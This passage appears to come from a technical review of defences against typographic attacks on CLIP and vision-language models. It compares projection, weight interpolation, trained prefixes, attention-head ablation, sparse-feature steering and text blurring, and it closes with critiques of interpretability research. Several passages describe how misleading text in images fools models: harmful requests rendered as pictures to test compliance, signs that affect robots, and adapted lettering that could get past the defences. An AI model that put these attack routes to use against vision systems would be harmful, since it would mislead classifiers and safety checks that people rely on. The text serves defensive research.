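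The first two terms pull together everything that shows or names the object. The third pushes the altered photograph away from the string. The last term keeps the rows of W perpendicular and of length one, so that W selects part of the space without stretching it. With all the terms in place, accuracy on images with added text rose from 33.0% to 40.6%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. Without the last term, accuracy on ordinary images fell to 12.9%.

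The researchers then photographed household objects with misleading labels attached. The projection raised accuracy on these 180 photographs from 49.4% to 77.2%, although training had used only typed text.

This is a borderline case of interpretability-driven repair. Materzyńska and colleagues set out to find the part of CLIP's embedding space that encodes spelling, and they found that 64 dimensions were enough to capture it when they trained a second matrix with the opposite aim. But they found the subspace by minimising a loss, so they didn't need to know which neurons or heads put the spelling there.

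Changing only the text vectors would give the same answers, as it would when removing a background direction from the final image vector. For an image vector x and a text vector t, (Wx)·(Wt) = x·(WᵀWt), so one could keep x unchanged and replace each t with WᵀWt divided by the length of Wt.

### PAINT

Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, change the image encoder itself. Their method, PAINT, first fine-tunes CLIP on images that contain the fault, then mixes the old and new weights:

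w = (1 − α)·w₀ + α·w₁

In this mixture, w₀ is the original weights and w₁ is the fine-tuned weights. If a weight was 1.0 before fine-tuning and 1.2 after, α = 0.35 gives 1.07. Brown and colleagues later used the same mixture to soften edits to a single layer.

For typographic attacks, the researchers wrote the name of a wrong class on each scene photograph they used from the SUN397 dataset. They kept the text vectors fixed during fine-tuning, so the repaired model still accepts any list of classes. They normally choose α by testing several mixtures on held-out images and keeping the one with the best average accuracy on the faulty task and ImageNet.

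Mixing two sets of weights tends to work when one came from fine-tuning the other, even though neural networks are nonlinear and a mixture of two good sets could easily be bad. It works especially well in large models, whose weights change less during fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues also tried stopping training early, lowering the learning rate and penalising movement away from the original weights. These methods reached about the same trade-offs as mixing, but each new compromise needed another training run, whereas α can be changed after training with almost no computation.

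PAINT raised the accuracy of a CLIP ViT-L/14 model by 41 percentage points on 110 photographs of objects with notes attached, while lowering its accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attacks but easier to repair.

Santurkar and colleagues had objected that someone who fine-tunes a model can't know in advance how far the effects will generalize. Here, what the model learned from typed scene names generalized to handwritten notes on objects the fine-tuning had never covered. The "iPod" edit by Santurkar and colleagues, by contrast, had dealt with only one word.

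### Defense-Prefix

In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui add one artificial word to the prompt, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". The text encoder represents each word as a vector, and they train only the vector for [DP], leaving both of CLIP's encoders unchanged.

The training uses pairs of images, one ordinary and one with a wrong class name written on it, and minimises

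loss = L_defence + 3·L_identity

L_defence is the usual classification error on the attacked image, with [DP] in front of every class name. L_identity measures how much adding [DP] changes the model's probabilities for the ordinary image. Average accuracy on ten standard datasets fell from 61.6% to 55.4% without L_identity, but only to 60.9% with it.

Because the prefix goes before any class name, it also works in systems that use CLIP's text encoder for other tasks. Azuma and Matsui added it to RegionCLIP, which finds objects in an image and names them. When they supplied the correct boxes around the objects and wrote misleading text in each, the prefix raised the detection score on a standard dataset from 25.0 to 41.0. The score without an attack was 65.5. When RegionCLIP had to find the boxes itself, the gain was much smaller, from 11.0 to 14.4.

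### The three defences side by side

Azuma and Matsui also ran all three defences on the same model, CLIP ViT-B/32. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two columns are averages over the ten standard datasets, and the last three show accuracy on the photographed test sets from the three papers.

| Defence | Ordinary images | Typed text added | Materzyńska photographs | PAINT photographs | Defense-Prefix photographs |
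|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 34.6 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 47.2 |
| Projection | 49.5 | 37.4 | 77.8 | 55.5 | 57.6 |
| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 53.2 | 58.2 | 53.6 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 71.9 | 63.6 | 58.0 |

The projection is the hardest to recommend because it lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 12 points, and on photographs of food from 84% to 55%. Defense-Prefix lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on average, though by four points on textures.

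On real photographs, Azuma and Matsui report an average accuracy of 64.5% for their method and 63.6% for the projection, with each test set weighted equally. If each photograph is weighted equally instead, their method gets 773 of 1,281 right and the projection gets 770. Small differences here mean little, because even a prefix trained with L_identity alone, which was meant to change nothing, raised the average on real photographs from 46.8% to 51.2%.

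PAINT is probably better than its row in the table suggests. It gained eight points on its own photographs in Azuma and Matsui's tests, compared with 41 in the original paper. The original result came from a larger model, which had more to gain, and from different training images. Azuma and Matsui also fixed α at 0.35 and list a batch size of 16, whereas Ilharco and colleagues normally used 128. Even so, PAINT beat the next-best defence against typed text by almost six points.

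Researchers could use these methods without finding the component that reads text. They only had to know that written words were the problem and have a program that writes wrong words on pictures. Such a program is easy to make and labels its own output, so producing training examples takes almost no effort. Repairs for classifiers that rely on bandages or hospital tags rarely have that advantage. An interpretability-driven repair for typographic attacks therefore has to compete with training that is easy and fairly effective.

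### The photographed test sets

Each of the three papers produced a set of real photographs that researchers still use. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (November 2026) evaluates its defence on all three sets.

| Test set | Photographs | Objects | Written words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |
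| RTA-100 (Azuma and Matsui) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The first set uses only eight words, so a defence could do well on it by handling those and failing on all others. This may partly explain why the projection gained 35 points there but only five and ten on the other sets. Later papers count 171 photographs of 19 objects in this set instead of 180 of 20. Both counts give nine photographs per object, which would fit one with each of the eight words and one with no word.

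The PAINT set has more variety but is small. At 60% accuracy on 110 photographs, the standard error is almost five points, and Defense-Prefix and PAINT differ by six photographs. RTA-100 is large enough to reduce this problem. Azuma and Matsui varied the handwriting, the colours of the tag and pen, and the distance from the object, but they took every picture with the same phone model and chose the words from the same list as the objects.

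The papers also give the model different answer choices. Ilharco and colleagues had it choose between the object and the written word, while Azuma and Matsui offered the names of all the objects and tags in the set. None of the three sets pairs each attacked photograph with a copy without the word, so the model may have answered wrongly because the word misled it or only because the object was hard to recognise.

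### SCAM

Westerhoff and colleagues built *SCAM* to address these problems. Nine people took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object with sticky notes bearing 206 different words. Some of the words matter for driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". The researchers then made two edited versions of each photograph. In the clean version, they covered the writing with the colour of the note. In the other, they typed the same word back onto the note.

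One study tested 99 CLIP-type models by having each choose between the object in a picture and the word written in it. Handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and typed words by 36. The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 fell from 99% to 40%, meaning it chose the word over the object in most pictures.

For these models, typed attacks are a harsher test than handwritten ones, although Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that they are a reliable stand-in for handwriting. Among the models that did well on clean pictures, the typed word misled the model on an average of 154 pictures where the handwritten one did not, and the reverse happened on only 18. A defence trained on typed text is therefore trained on the harder case, which helps explain why all three defences also worked on real handwritten notes.

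Vulnerability varied widely among models with the same design. For ViT-B/16 models, accuracy on the attacked pictures ranged from 68% to 92% across training datasets. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute this to the choice of dataset, but the amount of training differed too. According to the model names, the most robust ViT-B/16 models had processed about a billion examples, while the vulnerable ones had often processed 13 billion or more. Some ViT-B/32 models trained on only 128 million examples lost no accuracy under attack, but they were about ten points worse on the clean pictures. Some of the robust models probably resist the attack because they have not learned to recognize text well.

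Models that divide the image into smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they can detect smaller letters. Larger notes were more effective than small ones. The number of parameters made no clear difference.

### Newer vision-language models

In 2021 The Decoder reported OpenAI's view that the vulnerability was a peculiarity of CLIP that came from training on text and images together. Larger systems built on CLIP's image encoder inherited it. Westerhoff and colleagues had eleven vision-language models, which pass an image encoder's output to a language model, choose between the object and the written word:

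| Model | Clean pictures | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

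The two LLaVA models use the same image encoder, which scores 34% on these pictures by itself, but the one with the larger language model did much better. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models also did better on reading tests. So a system can become more robust without losing its ability to read, and none of the repairs to CLIP's encoder is designed to do this. The Llama 3.2 result shows that size alone does not guarantee robustness. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt made almost no difference.

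In one preliminary experiment, a more robust encoder did not help either. The researchers trained a LLaVA model around an encoder that loses 25 points under attack instead of 65, and the model was no more robust than the original. Repairing CLIP may therefore help a larger system less than zero-shot classification results suggest. Liu and colleagues had more success in 2026 by changing components of the encoders inside existing vision-language models, which substantially improved the models' answers to questions about attacked images.

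The newest models in the *SCAM* comparison date from 2025, and much of the later work studies written instructions instead of wrong labels. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested 1,000 harmful requests on four models, both as ordinary text and as pictures of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 47% of the typed requests and 22% of the pictured ones, while GPT-4o complied with 36% and 8%. Mistral-Large-3 and Qwen3-VL complied with both forms at about the same rate. Very small lettering had almost no effect on any of the four models.

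Robots face a similar problem, because anyone can put a sign in view of a robot's camera. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes earlier attacks in which text in a scene changed what a robot did, and studies text that makes the robot's model reason for too long. In both kinds of attack, the model may recognise every object correctly and still be affected by the text, so a defence that only corrects object labels would not be enough.

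## Disabling the attention heads that read text in CLIP

The trained defences against typographic attacks do not require knowing where CLIP reads text. Hufe and colleagues instead looked for the attention heads that read text and switched them off. Their method, Dyslexify, needs no training and makes CLIP much harder to mislead. It also makes CLIP worse at reading, and in their own tests the simpler method of blurring any text before the image reaches CLIP worked better.

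### Where the word enters the class token

The researchers studied five CLIP vision transformers of increasing size (ViT-B, L, H, G and bigG). They wrote the name of a wrong class on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the class token's activations alone. One was trained to identify the object and the other to identify the written word.

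The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose sharply, exceeding 99% at the last layer of every model. Attention blocks raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP blocks, which can't move information between tokens, tended to lower it. The researchers therefore searched only among attention heads.

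To rank the heads, they measured how much of the class token's attention goes to text:

T(head) = sum over images of (attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches)

The denominator leaves out the weight that the class token puts on itself. For example, if a head puts 0.2 on the class token, 0.6 on patches with text and 0.2 on the other patches, that image adds 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 to its score. The researchers computed the scores on 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom, so they knew which patches contained it. In ViT-B, most heads did not attend preferentially to text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's accuracy rose steeply only after the layers that contain these heads.

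### The search for heads to ablate

A high score shows only that a head attends to text. To decide which heads to switch off, Hufe and colleagues measured what happened to accuracy on ordinary and attacked images from ImageNet-100:

1. Take the highest-ranked head not yet tried and ablate it together with the heads already chosen.
2. If accuracy on attacked images does not rise, turn the head back on and try the next one. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
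3. If accuracy on ordinary images is now at least one percentage point below the original model's, leave this head on and stop.
4. Otherwise, keep the head off and return to the first step.

Ablating a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. Its contributions to the patch tokens stay as they were.

The table shows how many heads the search chose and each model's accuracy in per cent before and after, on the three photographed test sets and on ordinary images:

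| Model | Heads ablated | RTA-100 | Materzyńska photographs | PAINT photographs | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 56.3 → 68.3 | 53.9 → 85.0 | 58.2 → 72.7 | 74.4 → 75.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 | 54.4 → 71.0 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 61.8 → 76.4 | 79.8 → 79.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 | 53.1 → 68.3 | 45.6 → 72.2 | 49.1 → 70.9 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| ViT-G | 29 | 50.0 → 62.0 | 57.8 → 67.2 | 55.5 → 71.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 |
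| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.0 → 72.9 | 48.3 → 68.3 | 47.3 → 69.1 | 85.1 → 84.7 |

The eight heads are 5.6% of the 144 in ViT-B. For the larger models, the paper's totals equal 12 heads per layer, but these models have 16. Either the totals are too low or the search left out some heads.

The gains are large and carry over from typed text to handwritten notes. However, the search used class labels and remeasured accuracy for each head it tried, so the attention score only set the order in which it tried them. Hufe and colleagues did not run the same search with the heads in random order, which would have shown how much the score contributed.

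### Turning the heads up and down

A second experiment gives better evidence of what the heads do. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that detects text has to put its weight somewhere even when an image has no text. In that case, the text heads seem to put it on the class token, which acts as an "attention sink". In ViT-B, the highest-scoring head put more weight on the patches when an image had added text. It also did so for some ordinary images, many of which contained watermarks or copyright tags.

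The researchers then set the sink by hand in the chosen heads:

new weight on the class token = α

new weight on patch t = (1 − α) · (old weight on t) / (sum of old weights on all patches)

In the example above, setting α to 0.6 would halve the weight on text from 0.6 to 0.3 and the weight on the other patches from 0.2 to 0.1. At α = 1 the head takes no input from the patches, and at α = 0 it takes all its input from them. Raising α made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. The paper's figure caption reverses this. An ablation that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce a smooth effect in both directions.

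### Comparison with Defense-Prefix

Hufe and colleagues compared their method with Defense-Prefix, the trained artificial word, on ViT-L. The last three columns show accuracy on ordinary images:

| Defence | RTA-100 | Materzyńska photographs | PAINT photographs | ImageNet-100 | Food | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 50.6 | 61.8 | 79.8 | 90.5 | 36.4 |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.2 | 82.8 | 71.8 | 81.7 | 89.8 | 32.9 |
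| Heads ablated | 71.0 | 60.6 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.3 | 34.6 |

Neither defence is clearly better here. Defense-Prefix has the higher average accuracy across the three attacked sets, 72.3% to 69.3%, but head ablation gets more photographs right overall, 903 of 1,290 against 850. The overall count is probably more informative, because it gives more weight to RTA-100, the largest and most varied set, and the Materzyńska photographs use only eight words. The five-point difference on the PAINT photographs is only five pictures.

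Head ablation needs no gradients, but it isn't always faster than training the prefix. On one high-end graphics processor, the search took about an hour for ViT-B, while training the prefix took four. For ViT-L, both took about six and a half hours. The search uses less memory and ran for every model on a 24-gigabyte card, where the prefix could not be trained for anything larger than ViT-L.

### Skin lesions

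The researchers also tested WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP ViT-L for diagnosing skin lesions. They added misleading diagnoses to the images as text and ran the same search, using one of the four datasets, ISIC2019, to choose the heads.

| Dataset | Ordinary images, before | Ordinary images, after | Attacked images, before | Attacked images, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8 | 77.5 | 55.2 | 70.9 |
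| Melanoma | 84.1 | 84.4 | 62.1 | 81.4 |
| BCN20k | 32.0 | 32.5 | 19.7 | 26.5 |
| HAM10k | 35.7 | 40.2 | 19.5 | 24.4 |

The repair undid nearly all of the damage on the Melanoma set but much less on HAM10k, which has seven possible diagnoses. Even without an attack, the model misclassified about two-thirds of the images in HAM10k and BCN20k, so added text is not its main problem on those datasets.

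### The loss of reading ability

Hufe and colleagues measured the main side effect, a loss of reading ability. They showed each model photographs of single words from a standard reading test and had it choose the word from a list of candidates. With a short list, ablating the heads cut accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% on ViT-B and from 63.5% to 51.3% on ViT-H. Across all five models and both list lengths, accuracy fell by about 9 to 30 percentage points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs, which the search for heads is designed to preserve, did not reflect this loss.

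Models that lost more of their reading ability were not better protected. With the short list, ViT-L's reading score fell 30 points and ViT-H's only 12, yet ViT-H gained more on two of the three photographed attack sets. The repair also weakened the models' ability to read without removing it, and ViT-bigG still chose the right word 54% of the time.

### Detecting and blurring the text

At a reviewer's suggestion, the researchers added a baseline that ignores CLIP's internals. An off-the-shelf text detector, PaddleOCR, draws a box around each piece of text, and a program blurs everything inside the boxes. CLIP then classifies the blurred picture as usual. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-100 pictures with typed text added:

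| Model | No defence | Heads ablated | Text blurred | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 67.9 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 74.3 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 80.5 |

On every model, blurring recovered more of the accuracy lost to the attack than head ablation did. On ViT-G, blurring recovered 90% and head ablation recovered 60%. Adding head ablation to blurring did not help. Blurring changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than 0.3 points in every model, while head ablation lowered it by up to 0.7 points.

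The test gave both methods an advantage. The search had chosen which heads to ablate using pictures of the same kind, and the text to be blurred was clean type in three common fonts, which is easy to detect. The researchers did not try blurring on the photographs of handwritten notes, where a detector might miss more of the text, or on the skin lesions, where blurring would be an obvious choice because a doctor rarely needs the model to read text in the picture.

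Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that blurring is a strong baseline and give two replies. The first is that the detector has to run on every image, whereas ablating the heads is a one-time step that leaves the model as fast as the original. This is an advantage for a service that handles billions of images or a device with little computing power. But the researchers did not measure the detector's running time, so the size of the advantage is unclear. If detection took 20 milliseconds per image, it would have to run on about 1.2 million images to take as long as the 6.7-hour search on ViT-H, and many users would never process that many.

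The second reply is that blurring gives no insight into how the model works, while head ablation shows that understanding the mechanism can lead to a useful repair. That is true, and the attention sink experiment does teach something about CLIP. But an engineer who wants a classifier to ignore written words gains nothing from knowing which heads read them if the resulting repair works less well than blurring.

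Blurring is also easier to undo. A system can blur the picture to identify an object and use the original to read a sign. With head ablation, it would have to keep two versions of the model or switch the heads on and off for each request.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) deletes individual sparse features rather than whole heads. Steering means setting a feature's activation by hand to change the model's output. Turning one feature up far enough made CLIP put nearly all its probability on "dragon" whatever the image showed. In the deeper layers, about 10 to 15% of features had a similarly strong and focused effect.

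To stop typographic attacks, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on the last layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32. They selected every feature j for which

average activation on attacked images > average activation on the same images without text + τ

They then added any feature whose direction was close to that of a selected one, in case the first step had missed some. With the settings that worked best on validation images, this gave 495 features, or 1% of the total. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points. The results on the photographed attacks, in per cent, were:

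| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT photographs | Materzyńska photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Sparse features deleted | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

Joseph and colleagues report the best result so far on the PAINT photographs, but that set is so small that one percentage point is about one picture. Deleting features worked about as well as Defense-Prefix, and both methods used pictures with and without added text. The two are easy to combine because deleting features changes the image encoder's activations, while Defense-Prefix changes the prompt. Combining them helped mainly on the set of photographs that contains only eight different words.

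The same method did little for Waterbirds. At best, it raised worst-group accuracy from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the researchers accepted a loss of up to four points in the other groups. Deleting neurons chosen in the same way had no effect, so the sparse features separated the background a little better than neurons did. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise gender and the spurious feature was blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Joseph and colleagues chose the sparse features using labels for the spurious feature, and an engineer with such labels could refit the last layer instead.

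### Steering the connections between components

A head sends its output to many later blocks, and only some of these connections may matter for an attack. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the connections that carry the written word. They run CLIP on a picture with the word and on a copy without it. For each connection, they replace the signal from the first picture with the signal from the second, and discard the connection if the score hardly changes.

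For each component in the remaining circuit, they compute the average difference between its activations with and without the word. They then subtract this direction from the component's output whenever the output points that way. The method resembles P-ClArC, but it acts at many places in the network and only when the direction is active.

They extracted circuits for 13 words that worked well as attacks and averaged the results on ImageNet. With large text, the share of pictures that the model labelled with the attacker's word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the text ran around the edge of the picture, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell further, from 57.1% to 49.9%. Random circuits of the same size did not have the same effect.

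Attack success is an incomplete measure of the repair. The attack almost never succeeded afterward, but the model still got half of the attacked pictures wrong.

### Scoring heads by what they pass on

Dyslexify ranks heads by where they attend, but a head can attend to lettering and pass on something else, such as its colour. Liu and colleagues take both into account. They choose a direction u in the head's output and compute g_j, how strongly the information taken from token j points along u. The head's output along u is then

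F = a_1·g_1 + a_2·g_2 + …

where a_j is the attention weight on token j. Because the weights must sum to one, giving more attention to one token takes some away from the others. If s_j is the raw attention score from which the head computes a_j, then F changes with s_j at the rate

a_j · (g_j − F)

This is positive if token j contributes more than the weighted average. The researchers set negative rates to zero and average the rest over the text patches to get A_text, and over the other patches to get A_other. The head's text attribution score for u is

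A_text / (A_text + A_other)

Suppose a head puts weight 0.5 on one text patch and 0.25 on each of two object patches. If g is 4 for the text patch and 0 for the object patches, then F = 2. The rate is 1 for the text patch and negative for the others, so the score is 1. If g is instead 0 for the text patch and 4 for the object patches, F is still 2, but only the object patches have positive rates, so the score is 0. Dyslexify's attention score is 0.5 in both cases.

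Liu and colleagues average this score over many random directions and ablate the heads that score well above the rest of their layer. The search uses 1,280 pictures with added text, needs no class labels to score the heads, and takes less than a minute for each of the five models. The argument about the computation needed to run the detector is therefore stronger here than it was for Dyslexify, because head ablation requires almost no one-time computation.

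### One dictionary for each head

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, published by the same group in November 2026, replaced the random directions with learned ones. It gives each head in the last fifth of the network its own sparse autoencoder dictionary, so every feature belongs to one head. A sparse autoencoder normally learns one dictionary for a whole layer, and its features can mix contributions from several heads. A shared final step combines the features of all the heads to predict what the attention block adds to the residual stream.

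The researchers give each feature the text attribution score described above and a clarity score, which needs no added text. The clarity score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate the feature most. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because those images look alike, while a feature for lettering scores low because it responds to camera lenses, book covers and shop signs, which have little else in common. The researchers average each score over a head's features and select heads with unusually low clarity or unusually high text attribution.

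A selected head need not be off for every image. In the gated version of the method, the researchers measure the size φ of the head's contribution to the class token. They compare it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ for ordinary images without text, and suppress the head only if

(φ − μ) / σ > θ

If the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and θ is 1, the head stays on unless its contribution exceeds 12. Reactive correction limits the damage from P-ClArC in the same way.

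The table gives average accuracy over the five CLIP models. The last column covers ImageNet-100 pictures to which an image generator added text in forms such as neon signs, billboards and speech balloons.

| Defence | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Materzyńska photographs | PAINT photographs | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
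| Dyslexify, rerun | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Dyslexify, as published | 81.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 72.2 | – |
| Heads chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text attribution, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

Across five models, the published version of Dyslexify beat Defense-Prefix on all three photographed datasets. This result is clearer than the one on ViT-L alone. The new methods did even better on the RTA-100 and Materzyńska photographs, but not on the PAINT ones.

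The percentages for individual models imply that the researchers tested their own methods on 160 of the Materzyńska photographs and the other methods on 180. The extra 20 are probably the ones with no misleading word, which CLIP nearly always classifies correctly. If so, the table slightly understates the new methods' lead on this set.

Gating reduced the accuracy lost on ordinary images. The largest loss was 3.3 points, on ViT-bigG with heads chosen by clarity, and gating cut it to 0.4. But gating also lowered accuracy on attacked images, by up to 5.6 points on average. The rule is less selective than "abnormal firing" suggests. In four of the ten combinations of model and score, the best θ was 0.25. If a head's contributions followed a bell curve, about 40% of ordinary images would exceed that threshold. The gated version also relies on labels, because θ was tuned on labelled images with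 added text.

### Whether the dictionaries help

A control experiment shows that the choice of heads matters. For each model, the researchers ablated 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each as large as the set chosen by clarity. On average, ablating a random set changed accuracy under attack by −5 to +8 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 4 to 12 points. The heads chosen by clarity did better than the best of the 20 random sets on every model, although the margin on ViT-bigG was only 0.2 points.

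The dictionaries contribute less. Random directions averaged 71.7% on RTA-100 and 77.0% on the generated text, slightly above the learned features. In an appendix, the researchers compare each ranking of heads with the measured effect of ablating each head alone. A ranking by text attribution without a dictionary agreed with the measured effects slightly better than the ranking from the per-head dictionaries. The researchers accept that the simpler rankings are as good for defence alone.

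The dictionaries add the clarity score, which gave the best ranking and doesn't require pictures with added text. Such pictures are easy to make, so the score saves little effort for typographic attacks. It might be more useful for faults that can't be reproduced by pasting something onto an image.

The main comparison leaves out blurring, even though Dyslexify's appendix had already shown that blurring beats Dyslexify's head ablation by an average of 4.4 points on typed text. Choosing heads by text attribution beat Dyslexify by about five points on the generated text, but the images differ, and a detector might miss a carved or neon word. Only a direct test can show whether the newer methods are better or worse than blurring.

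### Text that reaches a vision-language model

All of these repairs work best for a classifier that uses only the class token. Vision-language models such as LLaVA pass the patch tokens to the language model, and Hufe and colleagues point out that Dyslexify leaves the text in those tokens. Its benefit may therefore not carry over to these models.

Liu and colleagues set the selected heads' output to zero for every token. Across seven vision-language models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about attacked pictures rose by between 0.0 and 1.7 points, a small improvement that they describe as substantial.

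The random control in the November paper is more discouraging. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters answered 94.8% of the questions correctly on clean pictures and 50.7% on the easiest attacked ones. Ablating the selected heads raised accuracy on those attacked pictures to 51.7%, and ablating the same number of random heads raised it to 51.8%. Ablating the selected heads did better only on the hardest questions, by 0.9 points. The researchers therefore do not claim that their choice of heads is better than a random one in these larger systems.

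Editing the picture avoids the problem, because neither the class token nor the patches then contain the misleading word. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) presents a defence of this type for vision-language models. The method finds the text most likely to affect the answer, makes two copies of the picture with that text replaced by different irrelevant words, and checks whether the model's answers agree. The paper reports a recovery rate of 68 to 75% and a harm rate of about 1% on four models. These results are not directly comparable with those of head ablation because the benchmarks differ. But the method needs no access to the model's internals, so it can be used with closed commercial models.

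### Attacks adapted to the defence

Security researchers usually test a defence with attacks designed to get around it, because a defence that stops existing attacks may still fail against someone who knows how it works. Hufe and colleagues say this is not feasible here because written words are not differentiable, so an attacker can't adjust them by following a gradient. This is a weak reason to skip the test, since an attacker could try a few hundred combinations of word, font, size and position on the repaired model and keep whichever works best. The repaired models can still read many words, so the attacker would have a weakness to exploit.

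The November paper does not test adapted attacks either, but its appendix suggests which ones might work. Replacing the added words with scrambled letters barely changed how the text attribution score ranked the heads on ViT-B. The selected heads therefore seem to respond to the look of writing in general, so changing the word alone would probably not get past the defence. Strongly warped or very faint lettering might get past it, and so might text that the remaining heads can read.

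Blurring has a similar weakness, since an attacker could look for lettering that CLIP can read but the detector misses. Nobody has tested either defence this way, so blurring is known to beat head ablation only against attackers who don't adapt.

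## The argument that interpretability rarely beats simpler methods

Blurring typed words protected CLIP better than switching off the heads that read them. On Waterbirds, refitting a classifier's last layer beat switching off its harmful filters. Such results support a general criticism of interpretability research, which has three premises:

1. People want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as finding or repairing a fault.
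2. Tools that serve the same purpose should meet the same standard.
3. By that standard, interpretability tools rarely beat simpler methods.

If all three claims are true, an engineer with a faulty classifier should usually try the simpler methods first. Experiments can show how often interpretability tools outperform those methods, but whether that is the right test depends on the goal of the research.

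### The critics

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued for the first premise in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She wrote that people who complain that a model is a black box often have a further goal, which they may be able to reach without interpreting anything. For example, a hospital may want a classifier to ignore bandages. If covering the bandages in the training pictures achieves that, nobody has to find the component that detects them. Krishnan argued that treating interpretability as the problem to solve hides solutions like this one.

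In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), Räuker and colleagues reviewed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks. They criticised the common practice of supporting a method with hand-picked examples, which show its best results rather than its typical ones.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote that survey and led the trojan benchmark, developed the full argument in a series of essays in 2023. He argued that researchers should compare interpretability tools with other ways of studying a model, not only with each other. An engineer can learn about a model by measuring its accuracy on a test set, building an adversarial example or tracing a circuit of neurons, he wrote, and the best method is the one that helps most. He wanted researchers to test their tools on three kinds of task: predicting how a model will handle new inputs, guiding edits to it, and replacing it with a simpler system that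 does the same job.

His harshest criticism was of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out step by step how a network computes its answers. He said it relied on toy problems and much expert labour, and had not produced tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. But he called exploratory research valuable, and objected mainly to how much of the field's effort went into it.

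### The gorilla case

Casper illustrated the argument with a parable based on a real fault. In 2015, Google's new Photos app, which automatically labels users' pictures, tagged two Black people as "gorillas". A Google executive called the error "100% not OK", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

In the parable, a researcher named Alice puts great effort into understanding the network. She identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and supports her account with five types of evidence. Someone else then edits the model based on her account, but the account is slightly wrong, and the edited model labels many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data instead and sees that it contains few Black people. He suggests adding more and retraining, which mostly fixes the problem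 without side effects.

The parable is a good argument for giving Alice no extra credit for the difficulty of her method, but it isn't evidence that methods like hers usually lose, because Casper chose the ending. In practice, both interpretability-based and simpler repairs have gone wrong. Removing an artifact's direction from a VGG16 halved its accuracy on clean skin-lesion images, much as Alice's edit backfired. Fine-tuning also backfired when Santurkar and colleagues trained CLIP on a teapot with an "iPod" label attached, and the model began to mistake real iPods for teapots.

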